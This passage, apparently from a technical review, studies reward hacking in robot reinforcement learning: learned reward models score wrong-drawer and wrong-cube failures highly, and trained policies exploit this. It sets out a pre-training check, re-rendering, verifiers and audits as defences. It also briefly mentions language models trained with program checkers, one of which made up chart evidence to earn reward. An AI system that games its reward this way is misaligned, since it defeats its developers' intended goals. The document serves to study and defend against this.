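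The calculation also assigns one score to each class of outcome, but scores vary within a class, and the exponential gives the highest ones the most weight. Luo and colleagues therefore reweighted all 512 attempts individually, choosing β to match the measured increase in reward. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The average increases over eight training runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the prediction had the right direction but underestimated the wrong-object failures. This may be partly because training also creates new behaviour, which reweighting existing attempts cannot capture.

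When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, the formula gives a simple rule:

rate of change of log(share of an outcome) = average score of that outcome − average score of all attempts

As 1/β increases from zero, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, the average score over all attempts is 0.32. Successes score 0.32 above that average, wrong-object failures 0.29 above it, and other failures 0.14 below it.

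Stronger optimisation can reduce success, because the policy concentrates on whichever outcomes score highest. Luo and colleagues' second starting policy, which had already received some training with learned rewards, had a 23.0% success rate and a 16.6% rate of wrong-object failures. Robometer gave the wrong-object failures an average score of 0.70, the successes 0.63, and the remaining failures about 0.13. Under the same one-score simplification, β = 0.5 raises success to 36% and wrong-object failures to 30%. Stronger optimisation, with β = 0.02, reduces success to 4% and raises wrong-object failures to 96%.

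Luo and colleagues saw similar reward hacking when they froze the diffusion model and trained only a selector that chooses among 24 sequences of input noise, an approach related to DSRL. In two runs with GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts within small groups, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 in one run and from 14 to 53 in the other. Successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This kind of reward hacking is easier to notice because the success rate falls.

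What an outcome competes with depends on the policy. In the stacking task, the arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so learning to stack from one position meant giving up stacks from the other. Robometer also preferred stacks from one of the positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted the result for three arrangements before training:

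| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Wrong-object stacks before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy of a similar red in the preferred position | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the preferred position, similar red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target in the less preferred position, with either a similar red or a blue decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |

In the last arrangement, Robometer distinguished the blue cube from the red one clearly enough to outweigh its bias toward a position. The policy made the same choice of position for both decoys, so training on the blue decoy also helped with the red one. Success reached 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third. Robometer was the reward model in all three arrangements, so whether a policy exploits a reward depends on the scene and the starting policy as well as on the reward model.

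### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that a developer can run before training a policy:

1. Run the starting policy 120 to 512 times.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, training will probably make them more frequent.

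For the drawer, step 4 compares wrong-object failures (0.61) with all attempts (0.32). For stacking, it compares stacks of the wrong cube (0.67 in the arrangement that went wrong) with stacks of the right one (0.55 in the same arrangement). The labels can come from a simulator or from a person who watches the videos. Either way, the check takes much less work than labelling the 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

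The check correctly predicted whether wrong-object failures would increase in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the whole diffusion model. It predicted an increase in five and no increase in four. They made seven of these predictions before training. In the starting policy's videos from the real arm, wrong-object failures had an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts, which was also a clear warning.

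Nine correct predictions are good evidence for the rule, but the studies are closely related. They cover two tasks, and eight of them use some version of Robometer. The policies were small specialists trained entirely in simulation. The partly open upper drawer also gave the robot an easy way to fail, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how common wrong-object failures are elsewhere.

The check also works only if someone thinks of the unwanted outcome in advance and the starting policy produces it often enough to estimate an average score. The starting drawer policy produced it in 72 of 512 attempts. If a robot discovers a trick only after hours of practice, the check can't detect it unless the developer repeats the check during training.

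### Removing the credit for the wrong object

If a reward fails the check, the developer has to change the reward. Luo and colleagues did this by editing the images given to the reward model, Robometer. After each simulated attempt, their program goes back to the eight moments that Robometer will evaluate. At each one, it returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the image again. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, and the instruction doesn't name that drawer, the edited images show it in its starting position, so the arm appears to have achieved nothing.

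This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. When policies were trained with this re-rendered reward, their success rate rose by 14.1 points and their wrong-object failure rate by only 1.9, nearly the same as with the ground truth. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, they never stacked the wrong cube, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained with the original Robometer reward.

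Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore past states and move individual objects, so it isn't available to a robot that practises in a real kitchen with only camera images. The method also stops rewarding the robot for moving other objects but doesn't penalize it for doing so. A robot that opens both drawers gets about the same reward as one that opens only the middle drawer, so a developer who cares about side effects needs to add another term to the reward.

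Several simpler repairs failed:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Train less | Wrong-object failures had already increased by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, and reached 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points after 20, 30 and 40 rounds |
| Subtract the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" | The difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes about 81% of the time |
| Render the images again without moving any objects back | In stacking, 47 to 91 of 128 attempts still ended with the wrong cube on the block |
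| Give no reward if an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm | Drawer successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 |

The subtraction failed because naming the top drawer raised the scores of attempts that opened the middle one. The 1 mm rule failed because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer.

A stricter success threshold would not have solved the problem either. In the experiments with the frozen diffusion model, a threshold of 0.6 accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. Thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 also accepted wrong-object failures more often than successes.

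### Other defences

Training a reward model on failures helps if they resemble the failures the policy will discover. Reward hacking increased substantially when SOLE-R1 was trained only on expert videos and reversed versions of them. Policies learned to hover near objects or line them up without completing the task. The full training data also included attempts with random wrong movements, which taught the model to distinguish being close to the goal from reaching it.

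But Liang and colleagues had trained Robometer on failures and mismatched instructions, and it still confused the drawers. To learn which drawer an instruction refers to, a model probably needs examples of the right action on the wrong drawer, which Luo and colleagues recommend adding to the training data.

Another approach is to judge how the scene is changing instead of how close it looks to the goal. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Reward*, trained a model on successful videos to predict how the image should change over the next half second. The image is represented as a vector, so the predicted change is also a vector. The reward compares it with the actual change:

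s = cos(angle between them) × m, where m = exp(−|log(predicted size / actual size)|)

reward = s − 0.3(1 − m), limited to the range from −1 to 1

If the scene changes in exactly the right direction but only half as much as predicted, m is 0.5 and the reward is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If the arm stops partway through the task, m is close to 0 and the reward is about −0.3, so the policy can no longer gain reward by waiting near the goal. The formula also penalises unusually large changes, which might discourage a policy from finding a faster method than its demonstrators used.

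Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward's reward with Robo-Dopamine's on two simulated tasks, using five training runs for each. By the end of training, policies trained with Dream2Reward almost always succeeded, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither task. The team also tested each policy at regular points during training. In the 20% of microwave-closing tests with the highest learned reward, the true success rate was 100% with Dream2Reward and 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine.

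The comparison didn't include a new run with Robometer. On recordings from real robots, Dream2Reward and Robometer detected failures about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.93. These figures are hard to interpret because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations and every failure came from a policy, so a model could do well partly by recognising how people move the robot. Zhang and colleagues also didn't report wrong-object failures separately.

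Appearance can still influence a reward model that judges the order of events. *RoboLongR* (2026) introduces such a model for tasks with several dependent steps. The model's score for a failed attempt at wiping a board rose slightly near the end because the scene looked like a finished job, but it stayed below the score for a proper attempt.

A verifier trained on outcome labels can correct the specific error. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had labelled, including attempts by policies that had practised with learned rewards. It gave wrong-object failures an average of 0.05, below its overall average of 0.12. These are the results from the second starting policy:

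| Reward | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer × verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Adding Robometer brought no detectable benefit over the verifier alone. This makes the verifier an effective defence against reward exploitation and weakens the case for a general reward model on this task. However, the verifier has to be retrained for every task, like the success classifiers in HIL-SERL.

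*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* also derives a dense reward from outcome labels. This reward improved success by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points in simulation and by 20 to 26 points on real robots. As the drawer task shows, we can't tell from gains in success alone whether other failures became more common.

An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores, so that a policy has to satisfy all of them. This helps when the models make different mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward, which are both based on Qwen3-VL, both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so requiring them to agree would probably not have prevented the failure. Luo and colleagues mention ensembles only as related work and didn't test one.

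People can catch errors that reward models share, provided they watch enough attempts and have a clear view. Forty labelled trajectories were enough for Guo and colleagues to find that the reward model in VLAW was too generous. But 40 attempts may be too few to detect a change in behaviour. In an early trial on the Franka arm, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% with 40 attempts per policy, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.22). The later study detected the effect with 120 attempts per condition.

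A good audit also records the type of failure, and the person judging shouldn't know which reward trained the policy. Audits have to continue during training because the policy's behaviour keeps changing. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) automates auditing for language models by looking for signs of exploitation in the reward model's internal representations. Whether this would work for robot videos is an open question.

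### Defences for generated reward code

A reward program that reads a simulator's variables isn't affected by how similar two drawers look, so better VLM instructions or re-rendered images would do little to improve it. It gives wrong rewards when it uses the wrong variable or leaves out part of the task, such as the pouring in the earlier kettle example.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model that answers questions about charts earned a high reward for the correct answer while making up the visual evidence for it. In both cases, the policy can do anything the reward doesn't check.

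A developer can do the same check before training with a generated reward program, by running it on recorded attempts, labeling those in which the kettle hovers without pouring, and seeing whether they score above average. The main difficulty is that policies trained on generated code often start with random movements, so the first attempts may contain no hovering. The developer would have to repeat the check as the policy improves, or write a simple controller that makes the kettle hover and measure its reward.

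Outcome labels and human audits also apply to reward code. In a search like Eureka's, the fitness function already serves as the verifier, so it needs the same scrutiny. An ensemble of reward programs might help if they measure success in different ways, but programs written by the same language model could all contain the same misunderstanding of the task. As a further defence, an engineer can restrict the extra terms in the code to the potential-based shaping described earlier, which is hard to do with a visual reward.

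The closest experiments on how policies exploit programmatic rewards train language models and use a program to check each answer. If training only reweighted existing behaviour, a model could only inherit exploits it already used. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that training can depart from this prediction because all prompts share one set of parameters. Hacking was more common when the same exploit worked on more prompts, although the learning rate determined whether hacking grew or shrank during training. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect.

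A robot policy that learns many tasks shares parameters between them. If a language model makes the same mistake in many of its reward programs, such as rewarding the robot for waiting beside an object, the policy might learn to exploit the mistake on one task and do the same on others. Nobody appears to have tested this on robots, but a developer can check whether the same failure occurs across tasks.
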